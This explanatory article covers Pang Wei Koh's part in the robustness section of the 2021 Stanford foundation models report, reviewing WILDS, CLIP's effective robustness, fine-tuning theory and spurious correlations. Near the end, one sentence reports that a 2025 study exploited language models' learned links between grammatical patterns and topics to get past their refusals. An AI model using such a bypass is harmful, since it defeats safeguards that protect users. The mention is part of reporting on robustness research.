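# Pang Wei Koh and the Robustness Section of the 2021 Foundation Models Report

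## What the 2021 report was and what Koh contributed

In August 2021, more than 100 researchers at Stanford University published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), a book-length survey of a new way of building artificial intelligence. In this approach, a developer trains one large model on a great deal of text or images, and other people then adapt it to tasks the developer may never have thought of. One of the researchers was Pang Wei Koh, then a doctoral student, who works on making machine learning reliable when the data in use differ from the training data. He is credited on the report's section about that problem, Section 4.8, "Robustness to distribution shifts", and on its section about education.

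The report came out of an informal community that students, faculty and researchers at Stanford formed in March 2021. From the start, it included people who wanted to use the new models in medicine or law and people with questions about ethics and economics. They found large gaps in their understanding of each other's fields, and the existing literature covered only parts of what they needed, so they wrote the overview themselves in about five months. Percy Liang, who started the project, led the writing with Rishi Bommasani. The same community led to Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. The report has 26 sections: six on what the models can do, three on applications, eleven on the technology and six on society. Much of it surveys earlier work. Section 4.8 contains no new experiments, so its claims are only as reliable as the studies it draws on.

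Bommasani and colleagues define a foundation model as any model "trained on broad data at scale" that people can adapt to a wide range of tasks. On Stanford's web page for the report, they add that the training generally uses self-supervision, which means that the training tasks come from the raw data and nobody has to label it. The three examples in the definition are BERT, GPT-3 and CLIP. Google's BERT is a language model that learned by guessing words removed from sentences. OpenAI's GPT-3 is a text model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). CLIP, also from OpenAI, learned from images and text together.

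This first, large-scale round of training is called pretraining. In fine-tuning, which comes afterwards, a developer continues training the model's parameters on labelled examples of one task, such as photographs tagged with the animal's name. Developers use this approach mostly because it saves money. Labels are expensive compared with raw data, so it makes sense to learn as much as possible from the raw data first.

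The drawback is that everyone builds on the same few models. By 2021, almost all the leading language systems were adapted from BERT or a handful of others, and any flaw in the original model could pass to every system built on it. Bommasani and colleagues chose the word "foundation" partly because a poor foundation endangers whatever is built on it. Many applications benefit at once if pretraining makes models more robust on unfamiliar data, but they may all fail in the same way if it does not.

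### Who wrote what

Each section of the report has its own list of authors. Section 4.8 lists Sang Michael Xie, Ananya Kumar, Rohan Taori, Tony Lee, Shiori Sagawa, Pang Wei Koh and Tatsunori Hashimoto, so Koh is sixth of seven. He is third of eleven on Section 3.3, "Education", after Ali Malik and Dorottya Demszky. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work, so these positions suggest that Koh led neither section. This is only a convention, though, and Bommasani and colleagues do not explain the order in their note on contributions.

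According to the report, many discussions ran across sections, so the people who shaped a section were generally a wider group than those listed on it. Not every author held every view in the report, either. Nobody can therefore credit a particular sentence of Section 4.8 to Koh or be sure that he agreed with it. He did put his name to the section, and he had already done substantial work on its subject.

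Koh was still early in his career. Innovators Under 35's profile *Pang Wei KOH*, which accompanied a 2022 award, describes him as a doctoral student at Stanford and an incoming assistant professor at the University of Washington. He has since taken up that post in the university's Allen School of Computer Science and Engineering, according to Schmidt Sciences' page *Pang Wei Koh*. Schmidt Sciences, which funds research, made him a fellow in 2024. He also holds two visiting posts, one as a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI and the other as a Singapore AI Visiting Professor.

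In the education section of Bommasani and colleagues, Malik, Koh and nine others separate two abilities that a program needs before it can give a student useful feedback. It has to know the subject, and it has to "notice", a technical term in education for working out why the student went wrong. Their example is a student who adds 26 and 19 and writes 315. A calculator can mark that wrong, but a good teacher sees that the student added the units to get 15, added the tens to get 3, and wrote the two results side by side. They thought that models such as GPT-3 already helped with subject knowledge, and cited a system that had graded a Stanford programming midterm as well as human teaching assistants did. Far fewer people had worked on noticing. The co-authors also worried that decision makers would treat any gain in productivity as a reason to do without human teachers, with effects on students'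 social and emotional development that are hard to predict. They expected that adapting language between a fifth-grade science class and a college physics class would be harder for a model than the usual move from one kind of text to another. This point is close to Koh's own field, but the section has eleven authors, so attributing it to him would be a guess.

### WILDS

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark that Koh and Sagawa led as equal first authors, is a better record of Koh's own thinking. It assembles ten datasets for testing how well models handle distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data a model was trained on for a task and the data it is used on. Researchers had mostly studied artificial shifts, such as changing the colours of handwritten digits, or training a model on cartoons and testing it on photographs. Koh and colleagues pointed out that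 a model can handle these shifts and still fail on real ones. Their datasets therefore come from practical work, and include wildlife photographs from different cameras, tissue slides from different hospitals, satellite images from different countries and years, product reviews by different customers, and computer code from different projects.

The mathematics behind the benchmark is simple. Every data point belongs to a domain $d$, such as a hospital, and each domain has its own distribution $P_d$. The training data are a mixture of these distributions with certain weights, and the test data are a mixture with other weights:

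$$P^{\text{train}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{train}} P_d, \qquad P^{\text{test}} = \sum_d q_d^{\text{test}} P_d$$

In domain generalization, the test hospitals all have a training weight of zero, so the model has to work in hospitals it has never seen. In subpopulation shift, every test domain appears in training but in a different proportion. The usual measure for subpopulation shift is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, because a good average can hide poor accuracy on one group.

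The hospital dataset, Camelyon17, contains 455,954 small image patches of lymph node tissue from five hospitals, and the model has to tell whether a patch contains tumour. A model with standard training had an in-distribution (ID) accuracy of 93.2%, measured on new patches from the hospitals it had trained on. Its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, measured on patches from a hospital it had never seen, was 70.3%. Half of the patches contain tumour, so guessing at random would score 50%, and the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing at the new hospital. Earlier research suggests that hospitals differ mainly in how they stain their slides. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because OOD accuracy varied a lot between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

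Koh and colleagues then tried three training methods that other researchers had designed for robustness. CORAL pushes the model's internal features to have the same averages and covariances in every domain. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) penalises features for which the best classifier differs between domains, and Group DRO concentrates on whichever group the model is currently getting most wrong. On the hospital data, all three did worse on average than standard training, at 59.5%, 64.2% and 68.4% respectively. They clearly improved results on only one of the ten datasets, where the model classifies online comments as toxic or harmless. Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy there from 56.0% to 70.0%, still far below the standard model's average of 92.2%.

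These numbers have two limitations. First, Koh and colleagues chose datasets on which performance fell sharply and left out others where it did not. They left out one set of driving images, for instance, where changes in weather, time and location made little difference to how well a model named the objects in view. So WILDS is good evidence that real shifts can do serious damage, but it does not show how often they do. Second, the two hospital scores come from different patches, and the unseen hospital's patches may be harder to read. For several datasets, the team made a stricter comparison by training a second model with some data from the test domains mixed in, then scoring both models on the test domains. If the second model does well, difficulty cannot fully explain the first model's lower score.

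After showing in WILDS that special training methods mostly failed, Koh and colleagues listed other directions worth trying. One of these, mentioned in half a sentence, was pretraining on additional outside data, which is the main argument of Section 4.8. Koh, Sagawa, Xie and Lee worked on both texts, and the WILDS acknowledgements thank the other three people who wrote Section 4.8 for advice. WILDS also contained an early sign that pretraining might not be enough. For the toxic comments, Koh and colleagues used DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT that had already been pretrained, and its accuracy was still only 56.0% on the worst group, compared with 92.2% on average.

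### Three distributions and three claims

WILDS has two distributions, one for training and one for testing. In Section 4.8 of Bommasani and colleagues, Xie, Koh and their co-authors add a third, for pretraining. The developer pretrains the model on a large and varied unlabelled dataset from a distribution $p_{\text{pre}}$. For each task $T$, the developer then adapts the model with labelled examples from an ID training distribution, $p_{\text{ID}}^{T}$, and tests it on an OOD distribution, $p_{\text{OOD}}^{T}$.

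Their example is a model that estimates poverty from satellite images. It is pretrained on unlabelled images from the whole world, which are plentiful, and fine-tuned on images from Nigeria labelled with the level of poverty on the ground. It is then tested in Malawi, where such labels are scarce. Household surveys are expensive, and many countries have few of them. WILDS includes a similar task with images from 23 countries. Koh and colleagues scored each model by the correlation between its estimates and the survey results, taking the lower of the urban and rural figures. Under the stricter kind of comparison, the correlation was 0.60 for a model trained on some data from the test countries and 0.45 for one trained on none.

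Malawi is out of distribution here only relative to the labelled Nigerian examples. The pretraining images cover the world, so they include Malawi's roofs, roads and fields, but the model has no labels showing which of these go with poverty there. A good OOD score in this sense therefore does not mean that the model can handle inputs unlike anything it was trained on. The distinction between data outside the labelled set and data outside the pretraining set mattered less when models learned only from labelled data. It matters a good deal once $p_{\text{pre}}$ includes much of the internet, and it is harder to apply when the developer does not disclose the pretraining data.

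Within this frame Xie, Koh and their co-authors make three claims:

1. Pretraining on unlabelled data is an effective, general-purpose way to raise OOD accuracy, whereas many other remedies work only for narrow kinds of shift.
2. Pretraining will not always solve the problem, and shifts that come from spurious correlations or from the passage of time are likely to remain.
3. Further research, for example on the choice of pretraining data and on better methods of adaptation, could make foundation models more robust than they were in 2021.

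They add a warning to the first claim. A pretrained model applies patterns learned from much broader data than a new task provides, which is one reason it handles unfamiliar cases better. Those patterns can include harmful associations, which also carry over to the new task.

### The 2022 revision

Bommasani and colleagues revised the report in July 2022, and some of the changes affect how strongly to read these claims. In the August 2021 text, the second claim concerned "certain shifts due to spurious correlations". A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but fails in the test data, as when a model recognises cows by the grass around them. The revision dropped "certain", so the claim now reads as a limit on pretraining in general, whereas the earlier wording allowed that only some special cases would cause trouble.

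The other small change concerns CLIP, the main piece of evidence for the first claim. In 2021 the co-authors described it as robust to "a class of" distribution shifts on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In 2022 this became "some benchmark" distribution shifts. The new wording is more modest because it refers only to test sets that researchers happen to have built, whereas "a class of" shifts suggests known boundaries that would let a developer tell beforehand whether a new situation falls inside them.

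The revision also adds a passage on adaptation, citing findings that fine-tuning a whole vision model can leave it with lower OOD accuracy than freezing all but its final layer. One of the new citations offers a theoretical explanation for a very simple kind of network. Xie, Koh and their co-authors had written in 2021 that the benefit of freezing parameters was poorly understood in general, and in 2022 they kept that sentence but added the word "still".

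## The claim that pretraining makes models more robust

Section 4.8's first claim, that pretraining generally raises OOD accuracy, depends on three conditions that Xie, Koh and their co-authors do not list separately. The pretraining data have to cover more than the labelled examples for one task do. The features the model learns from those data (the patterns it responds to, such as fur or rooftops) have to be useful on the OOD data too. And the gain in accuracy has to remain after a developer adapts the model to the task.

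*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani et al., 2021) cites studies in which pretraining helped with corrupted images, satellite images from new places and text on new topics. It gives figures only for CLIP. Both CLIP and a standard ResNet50 image classifier get 76% of ImageNet right, but CLIP does 6% better than the ResNet50 on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs collected in much the same way as ImageNet's own test set, and 35% better on ImageNet Sketch, a set of black and white drawings. According to the report, adversarial training, invariant risk minimization (IRM) and larger models had done little for "effective robustness" on these tests.

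### Effective robustness

Models that do better on familiar data usually do better on unfamiliar data too, so a good OOD score doesn't show that a model is unusually robust. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues measured how regular this relationship is. Koh, Sagawa and Taori worked on the study, which came out a month before the Stanford report. The team tested more than 3,000 models, from modern neural networks to older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests, using new data from each model's training distribution and data from a shifted one. They plotted each model as a point, with ID accuracy on one axis and OOD accuracy on the other.

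For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line once the team had rescaled both axes:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}) + b$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the probit function, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so an improvement from 98% to 99% counts for more than one from 50% to 51%. The slope $a$ and intercept $b$ differ from shift to shift.

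The line fit very closely, with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation it accounts for) of 0.996 across 219 models trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNetV2. $R^2$ was 0.995 across 1,060 models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and a re-creation of its test set. The line also held on real satellite images from WILDS, with an $R^2$ of 0.984. The fit was looser for WILDS wildlife photographs, with an $R^2$ of 0.881 for pretrained models and 0.536 for models trained from scratch. When the team varied the amount of training data, the length of training or the model's settings, the models moved along the line.

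Effective robustness is a model's height above this line. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, write it as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f))$$

where $\beta$ gives the OOD accuracy that ordinary models with the same ID accuracy reach. Section 4.8 instead defines the term as "the gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance". That is a different quantity, and the two can rank models in opposite orders.

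The raw scores for the CLIP example come from OpenAI's *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). The paper compares CLIP with an ordinary classifier, ResNet-101, which is a deeper version of the ResNet50 named in Section 4.8. OpenAI's researchers chose ResNet-101 because it matches their best CLIP model on ImageNet.

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP, zero-shot | Difference in points |
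|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ObjectNet (objects in odd positions and places) | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ImageNet-A (hard photographs) | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

On the drawings, the ResNet's accuracy falls by 51.0 points and CLIP's by 16.0. If the ResNet is typical of models trained on ImageNet, then $\beta(76.2)$ is about 25.2, so CLIP has an effective robustness of 35.0 points and the ResNet has none. On ImageNetV2, the ResNet's accuracy falls by 11.9 points and CLIP's by 6.1, and by the same calculation CLIP's effective robustness is 5.8 points.

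The loose definition works here because the two models have the same ImageNet accuracy, so the difference between their gaps equals the difference in effective robustness. It misleads when ID accuracies differ. For example, a model that guessed at random would have no gap. One CLIP-style model that Fang and colleagues trained on fewer than half a million images got 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on the drawings. Its gap is only 28.8 points, compared with the ResNet's 51.0, but it falls roughly on the same line as ordinary classifiers.

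The largest difference in the table, on ImageNet-A, should be discounted somewhat. The dataset's photographs were chosen because a ResNet-50 gets them wrong, so a similar model such as ResNet-101 was bound to do badly on them.

Effective robustness is also measured from a line relating ID to OOD accuracy, which some datasets lack. On Camelyon17, the WILDS dataset of tissue slides, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ID accuracy had anywhere from about 50% to 95% accuracy at the unseen hospital. Pretraining on ImageNet did not tighten the relationship. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) later showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse it, so that models with better ID accuracy do worse OOD.

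### Where CLIP's robustness comes from

CLIP differs from an ordinary classifier in several ways, so its scores alone don't show that broad data made it robust. Fang and colleagues tested five explanations for its robustness: the number of training images, their source, the captions used in training, the text prompts used in testing, and the contrastive loss, which trains the model to match each image with its caption.

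To isolate the effect of the captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one model on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with ordinary class labels. Both kinds of training gave roughly the same line, and both models were much less robust than OpenAI's CLIP.

They also tried to reproduce CLIP's robustness using hardly any language. They took almost 15 million captioned Flickr images, pretrained a model on the images alone, and then labelled an image only if its caption contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class, which gave them about 1.7 million labelled images. After fine-tuning on those, the model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on average on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the captions. The two models had similar effective robustness.

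The other explanations also failed, leaving only the source of the images. More than a hundred variations in the prompts produced no real gain, and several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet alone had little or no effective robustness. Earlier work had already ruled out the size of the training set, since training on a random subset of the same data moves a model along the line.

This result helps Section 4.8, whose claim is about unlabelled data. CLIP learned from captions, so a sceptic could have attributed its robustness to the language. Fang and colleagues found that captions matter mostly because they make it easy to collect varied images without labelling them. But the result also narrows the claim to pretraining on broad data, because pretraining on ImageNet did not produce effective robustness on ImageNet's shifted test sets, whatever the method. Miller and colleagues had similarly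 found that models pretrained on ImageNet stayed on the ordinary line for CIFAR-10 and the satellite images, though not for the wildlife photographs.

Models trained on different broad datasets can also differ in which shifts they handle well. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) lists scores for OpenAI's CLIP and for a copy trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images. The two models have the same design, were each trained on about 400 million images, and score almost the same on ImageNet, at 63.4% and 62.9%. But the copy scores 7 points higher on drawings and 10 points lower on ImageNet-A. A developer who knows only that a model was trained on hundreds of millions of images can't tell which shifts it will handle.

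### Overlap with the tests

If breadth is what helps, CLIP may do well on drawings simply because it has seen many of them. ImageNet Sketch is out of distribution for a model trained on ImageNet's photographs, but the web is full of drawings. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found near-duplicates in LAION-400M for 3.1% of the ImageNet Sketch images, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy also rose with similarity to its training data, from 35% on drawings with no close match to as much as 69% on those with duplicates.

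They then tested how much this mattered by finding the ImageNet image most similar to each test drawing and deleting every web image that was even closer to the drawing. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million training images and left the web data no more similar to the test than ImageNet is. When they retrained CLIP from scratch on the remaining images, its accuracy on drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ordinary model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score roughly 14%, so about 31 points of effective robustness remained.

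This defence of CLIP is weaker than it looks, because the deletion removed only images that closely resembled test images. It removed a drawing of a dog that was close to a test image, but left drawings of cats, chairs and other dogs, from which a model could still learn what drawings look like in general. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues counted such images in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024). They labelled 19,000 random web images by hand, along with samples from the standard test sets, and trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions such as drawings, paintings and clip art. Even with a strict threshold, 7.9% of the web dataset, or about 16 million images, were renditions, compared with 0.4% of ImageNet. About 12 million of them remained after the 2023 deletion.

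The team trained CLIP only on 57 million images that the classifier was confident were photographs. This model did noticeably worse on renditions. They concluded that examples from the test domain explain a significant part of CLIP's success, and that web-scale training creates an "illusion" of OOD generalization. "Illusion" is a little strong, because training on photographs did carry over to renditions to some degree.

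How damaging this is depends on what a developer wants from pretraining. In Section 4.8's poverty example, pretraining is meant to cover the test domain in advance, and the 2024 result suggests that this works. But CLIP's scores on drawings are weak evidence of how a model will do on a kind of image that its pretraining data lack. Researchers have begun to make tests for this, such as *LAION-C* (2025), a public OOD benchmark meant for vision models trained at web scale.

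Coverage does not explain how unlabelled images of Malawi help a model use labels from Nigeria. In Section 4.8, the co-authors put forward a hypothesis from earlier research, that pretraining brings a model's internal representations of two domains closer together, so a rule learned on one also fits the other. They propose controlled experiments to measure whether the distance between the representations is smaller with pretraining than without.

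But features could transfer even if pretraining doesn't merge the domains. Suppose a model represents tin roofs the same way in Malawi and Nigeria, but also represents a difference in soil colour between the two countries. The countries would still be easy to tell apart, and a rule about roofs would still transfer. The classifier that separated photographs from renditions was a fine-tuned CLIP model, which is weak evidence that pretraining had not merged those domains, although fine-tuning may have separated them again.

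### Whether the gain survives adaptation

The CLIP figures in Section 4.8 are zero-shot, meaning that OpenAI's researchers gave the model the names of the ImageNet classes but no labelled ImageNet examples. These figures are the section's main numerical evidence, but they don't directly measure the robustness of fine-tuned models, and in the section's framework the developer adapts the model first.

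OpenAI's researchers also ran a test closer to that framework. They kept CLIP's features fixed and trained a simple classifier on them using ImageNet's labels. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain they equated with about three years of progress in the field. Average accuracy on seven shifted test sets fell slightly. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, the closest copy of ImageNet, but fell by 2.8 on the drawings and 4.7 on the renditions. An ordinary model with 85.4% on ImageNet would do better under shift than one with 76.2%. CLIP did not, so it lost nearly all of its effective robustness.

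Accuracy itself held up much better. On the drawings, the adapted model would still score about 57%, more than twice the ResNet's 25%. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* calls any improvement in OOD accuracy relative robustness, whether or not it lifts a model above the line. Section 4.8 claims that pretraining raises OOD accuracy, which is relative robustness, but its leading example is about effective robustness. For adapted models, the claim about relative robustness is easier to defend. OpenAI's researchers noted a similar split in language models. One study had found that pretraining improved relative robustness in sentiment analysis, and another had found little gain in effective robustness in question answering.

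Later results were somewhat more favorable to CLIP. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) tested publicly trained CLIP models on five natural shifts and found that fine-tuning on ImageNet reduced their effective robustness but left a significant amount of it.

Developers can't always avoid the problem by using models zero-shot. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out that a model trained on a fixed body of data needs further adaptation for new tasks. The usual method is full fine-tuning, which also changes the pretrained features. The 2022 revision cites *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) for a theoretical explanation of why this can worsen performance on out-of-distribution data. Ananya Kumar also co-wrote Section 4.8.

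Their theory uses a very simple network, $f(x) = v^{\top}Bx$. The matrix $B$ turns an input into features, and the "head" $v$, the last layer, turns the features into an answer. Pretraining has produced a good $B$, but the head is new and starts at zero or at random. With training inputs $X$ and correct answers $Y$, the squared error on the training data changes with $B$ as follows:

$$\nabla_B L = 2\,v\,(XB^{\top}v - Y)^{\top}X$$

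Because of the final $X$, training doesn't change the features for a direction $u$ that never occurs in the training data, since $Xu = 0$. It does change the features for familiar directions, and the head adjusts to those changes at the same time. As a result, the head no longer suits the unchanged features that OOD inputs depend on.

For example, suppose the right answer is always $x_1 + x_2$, and pretraining has already found the perfect feature, with weights $(1, 1)$. The head is a single number that multiplies this feature, and it starts at zero. In every training example, $x_2$ is zero. Training only the head brings it to 1, which makes the model correct on all inputs. Training the head and the feature weights together, in very small steps, brings the head to about 0.79 and the weights to about $(1.27, 1)$. The model's answer is then about $x_1 + 0.79x_2$, which is correct on the training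 data but gives $x_2$ about a fifth too little weight.

Kumar and colleagues prove that in their setting, with perfect pretrained features and a randomly initialised head, the OOD error stays above zero throughout fine-tuning, so stopping early doesn't help. Training the head first and then fine-tuning everything does help, because the head already fits the features, so fine-tuning has little left to correct and, in the small example, would change nothing.

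Kumar and colleagues then compared the three methods on real networks and ten distribution shifts:

| Method | Average ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Last layer only | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Last layer first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training only the last layer beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten OOD test sets. The two exceptions were ImageNetV2 and a re-creation of CIFAR-10, both designed to be nearly identical to the original data. The advantage averaged 7 points, but most of it came from three test sets (ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and one where models train on sketches and are tested on other kinds of image), with differences of 18 to 24 points. On four of the others, it was under 5 points. Full fine-tuning can also do better when the pretrained features are poor, since there is less to damage.

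Measurements inside real networks only partly fit the theory. On one set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. The ID features moved more, as the theory predicts, but the OOD features moved almost as much. Training the head first cut both distances to about 0.001, which is good evidence that the two-step method works for the reason Kumar and colleagues give.

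Of the ten datasets, the satellite images are the closest to Section 4.8's poverty example. Kumar and colleagues trained models to classify buildings and land use in North America, then tested them on images from Africa and Europe. Accuracy on those two continents was 32.0% with full fine-tuning, 36.6% with only the last layer trained and 36.8% with the two-step method. The two-step model reached 51.8% on North American images, so better adaptation closed only a small part of the gap between continents.

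## Where the section said pretraining would fall short

Xie, Koh and their co-authors did not expect pretraining to close every gap like the one between continents. In Section 4.8 of Bommasani et al. (2021), they call foundation models "not a panacea for distribution shifts". They expected problems with spurious correlations, with extrapolation to data far from anything in the training set, and with temporal drift, as the world changes after training ends.

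### Spurious correlations

In the example of cows and grass, suppose grass appears behind 90% of cows and 30% of other animals, both in the pretraining photographs and in the labelled ones. If $s$ is the animal's shape and $g$ the background, and the two are independent for a given kind of animal, the correct odds that a photograph shows a cow are

$$\frac{P(\text{cow}\mid s,g)}{P(\text{other}\mid s,g)} = \frac{P(\text{cow})}{P(\text{other})}\cdot\frac{P(s\mid\text{cow})}{P(s\mid\text{other})}\cdot\frac{P(g\mid\text{cow})}{P(g\mid\text{other})}$$

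Grass triples the odds of a cow (0.9/0.3), and the absence of grass divides them by seven (0.7/0.1). A model that ignored the background would make more mistakes on both sets of photographs, because the background helps whenever the shape is unclear. More photographs of the same kind would only make the estimates of these factors more precise. So neither round of training teaches the model to ignore the grass, and it still has difficulty recognizing a cow on a beach.

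The co-authors thought pretraining could either reduce or increase a model's reliance on spurious correlations. A broad dataset might include enough cows on beaches to weaken the link, but it might also add new links, such as the demographic stereotypes that researchers had found in GPT-3. Different authors wrote the ethics section of the same report, and they called foundation models "no less likely to learn spurious correlations" than other models, which is a stronger claim than the evidence in Section 4.8 supports.

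Section 4.8 also warns that larger models alone won't fix the problem. It cites *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), which has Sagawa, Raghunathan and Koh as equal first authors. They trained networks of different sizes to tell blond from non-blond people in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with very few blond men. During training, they divided each example's loss by its group's share of the data, so that blond men counted as much as any other group. The smallest network had a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%. Networks large enough to fit every training example got less than 40%, even though their average accuracy was better. On Waterbirds, a set of land and water birds placed on matching or mismatched backgrounds, worst-group accuracy fell from 73.4% to at most 57.6%.

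Their explanation is that a large network can memorise exceptions, and training favours whichever solution leaves fewer to memorise. They tested this on 3,000 artificial examples in which the spurious feature matched the label 90% of the time. A model relying on that feature has 300 exceptions to memorise, while a model relying on the genuine feature, which was noisy, would get about 16% wrong and have roughly 480. When the spurious feature matched the label only 50% of the time, relying on it left 1,500 exceptions, and the large models did better on the worst group than the small ones.

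Increasing model size reduced worst-group accuracy only when training gave extra weight to the small groups. Without the extra weight, worst-group accuracy was poor at every size. This result also concerns the size of a model fitted to one labelled dataset, rather than the amount of pretraining.

*An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) found that size helped pretrained language models. Section 4.8 cites this study as evidence that pretraining can reduce the problem. The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In the training data, pairs that share most of their words usually do follow, but "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" doesn't imply that the manager saw them. On HANS, a test built around such exceptions, a BERT model without pretraining scored 49.9%, about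 the same as guessing. Pretrained BERT scored 62.5%, and a larger model pretrained on ten times as much text scored 77.1%.

The pretrained models relied on exceptions in the training data to learn the right rule. Of the 393,000 training examples, 727 broke the word-overlap pattern completely. When Tu and colleagues removed the examples that most strongly broke the pattern, most of the pretrained models fell to near chance, but removing the same number at random did not cause this drop. Pretraining helped little on PAWS, a test of whether two questions mean the same thing when one only rearranges the other's words. BERT scored 40.6% there without pretraining, and the best pretrained model scored 42.6%. The training data had 247 exceptions of this kind, which were harder to learn from because the sentences were longer and more complex.

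### Tests of CLIP and later models

CLIP's scores on drawings and renditions don't show how it handles groups within a dataset. Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, tested 11 foundation models on nine benchmarks and found gaps of up to 80.7 percentage points between average and worst-group accuracy. The largest gap isn't a case of spurious correlation, though. It comes from Living-17, where each class contains several kinds of animal (gibbons and gorillas both count as apes) and the model misses one kind almost entirely. These are the results for one version of CLIP:

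| Dataset | Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Zero-shot | 92.2% | 36.6% | 55.6 |
| Waterbirds | Last layer trained | 93.5% | 7.9% | 85.6 |
| CelebA | Zero-shot | 81.9% | 74.0% | 7.9 |
| CelebA | Last layer trained | 94.7% | 11.9% | 82.8 |
| Living-17 | Zero-shot | 86.7% | 6.0% | 80.7 |
| Living-17 | Last layer trained | 90.8% | 53.3% | 37.5 |

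CLIP classified hair colour fairly evenly across groups before it was trained on CelebA's labels, so most of its bias on that dataset came from the task data. On Waterbirds, the zero-shot model already had a large accuracy gap between groups, so pretraining must have contributed. Training only the last layer widened both gaps, although it protected OOD accuracy in experiments by Kumar and colleagues. It helped on Living-17, where the training groups were about the same size.

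Zhang and Ré also found that CLIP's features usually contain enough information to classify the neglected groups. Without changing CLIP, they trained a small add-on network to pull examples of the same class together. Worst-group accuracy rose by 8.5 to 56.0 points across the nine benchmarks compared with zero-shot classification.

Unlike Waterbirds and CelebA, the CounterAnimal dataset was designed around CLIP's own biases. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*. They collected about 13,000 photographs of 45 kinds of animal and sorted them by background, giving each animal an easy and a hard one. One CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass. Every CLIP model they tested did worse on the hard backgrounds. Among models trained on the same two billion images, the drop was 20.0 points for a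 medium-sized model and 10.6 for the largest. Increasing the data from 400 million to two billion images barely reduced the medium-sized model's drop, from 20.9 points to 20.0.

Wang and colleagues also report that ordinary ImageNet models lost less accuracy than CLIP, but this comparison is biased against CLIP. They kept an animal only if a particular CLIP model's accuracy changed by more than 5% between backgrounds, and they used the same model to decide which backgrounds were hard. ImageNet-A is instead biased against ResNets.

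It is also unclear whether the backgrounds cause the drop. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) describes a method that separates the animal from its background before classifying it. For two large CLIP models, this left the gaps almost unchanged, at around 10% and 6%. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the drop to camera angle, the size of the animal in the picture and confusion between similar species. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, with larger versions doing better, although CLIP was much worse at ambiguous names such as "crane". CounterAnimal is good evidence that CLIP has trouble with unusual photographs of animals, but weaker evidence that backgrounds such as grass and snow cause the trouble.

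Newer models that answer questions about images have similar weaknesses. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) presents 1,364 multiple-choice questions covering 124 types of spurious correlation, and the best of 15 models answered 37.1% correctly. The questions were built from mistakes that OpenAI's GPT-4o made, so the score exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use. Fine-tuning on examples of other spurious correlations raised accuracy to 78.4%, which suggests that models can learn to avoid shortcuts in general.

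*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that language models had learned to associate certain grammatical patterns with certain topics, and that the researchers could exploit this to get past a model's refusals. They couldn't confirm the cause in GPT-4o or Llama 4 because they didn't know what data those models had trained on, and they didn't test reasoning models. These studies all predate the strongest models of late 2026. Larger CLIP models did better, so the failures may have become rarer since.

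### Poor extrapolation or biased task data

Section 4.8 doesn't give a rule for predicting when pretraining will help. Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) propose one in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*. Under their rule, pretraining can help a model extrapolate to inputs unlike its task data, but it doesn't correct biases in that data.

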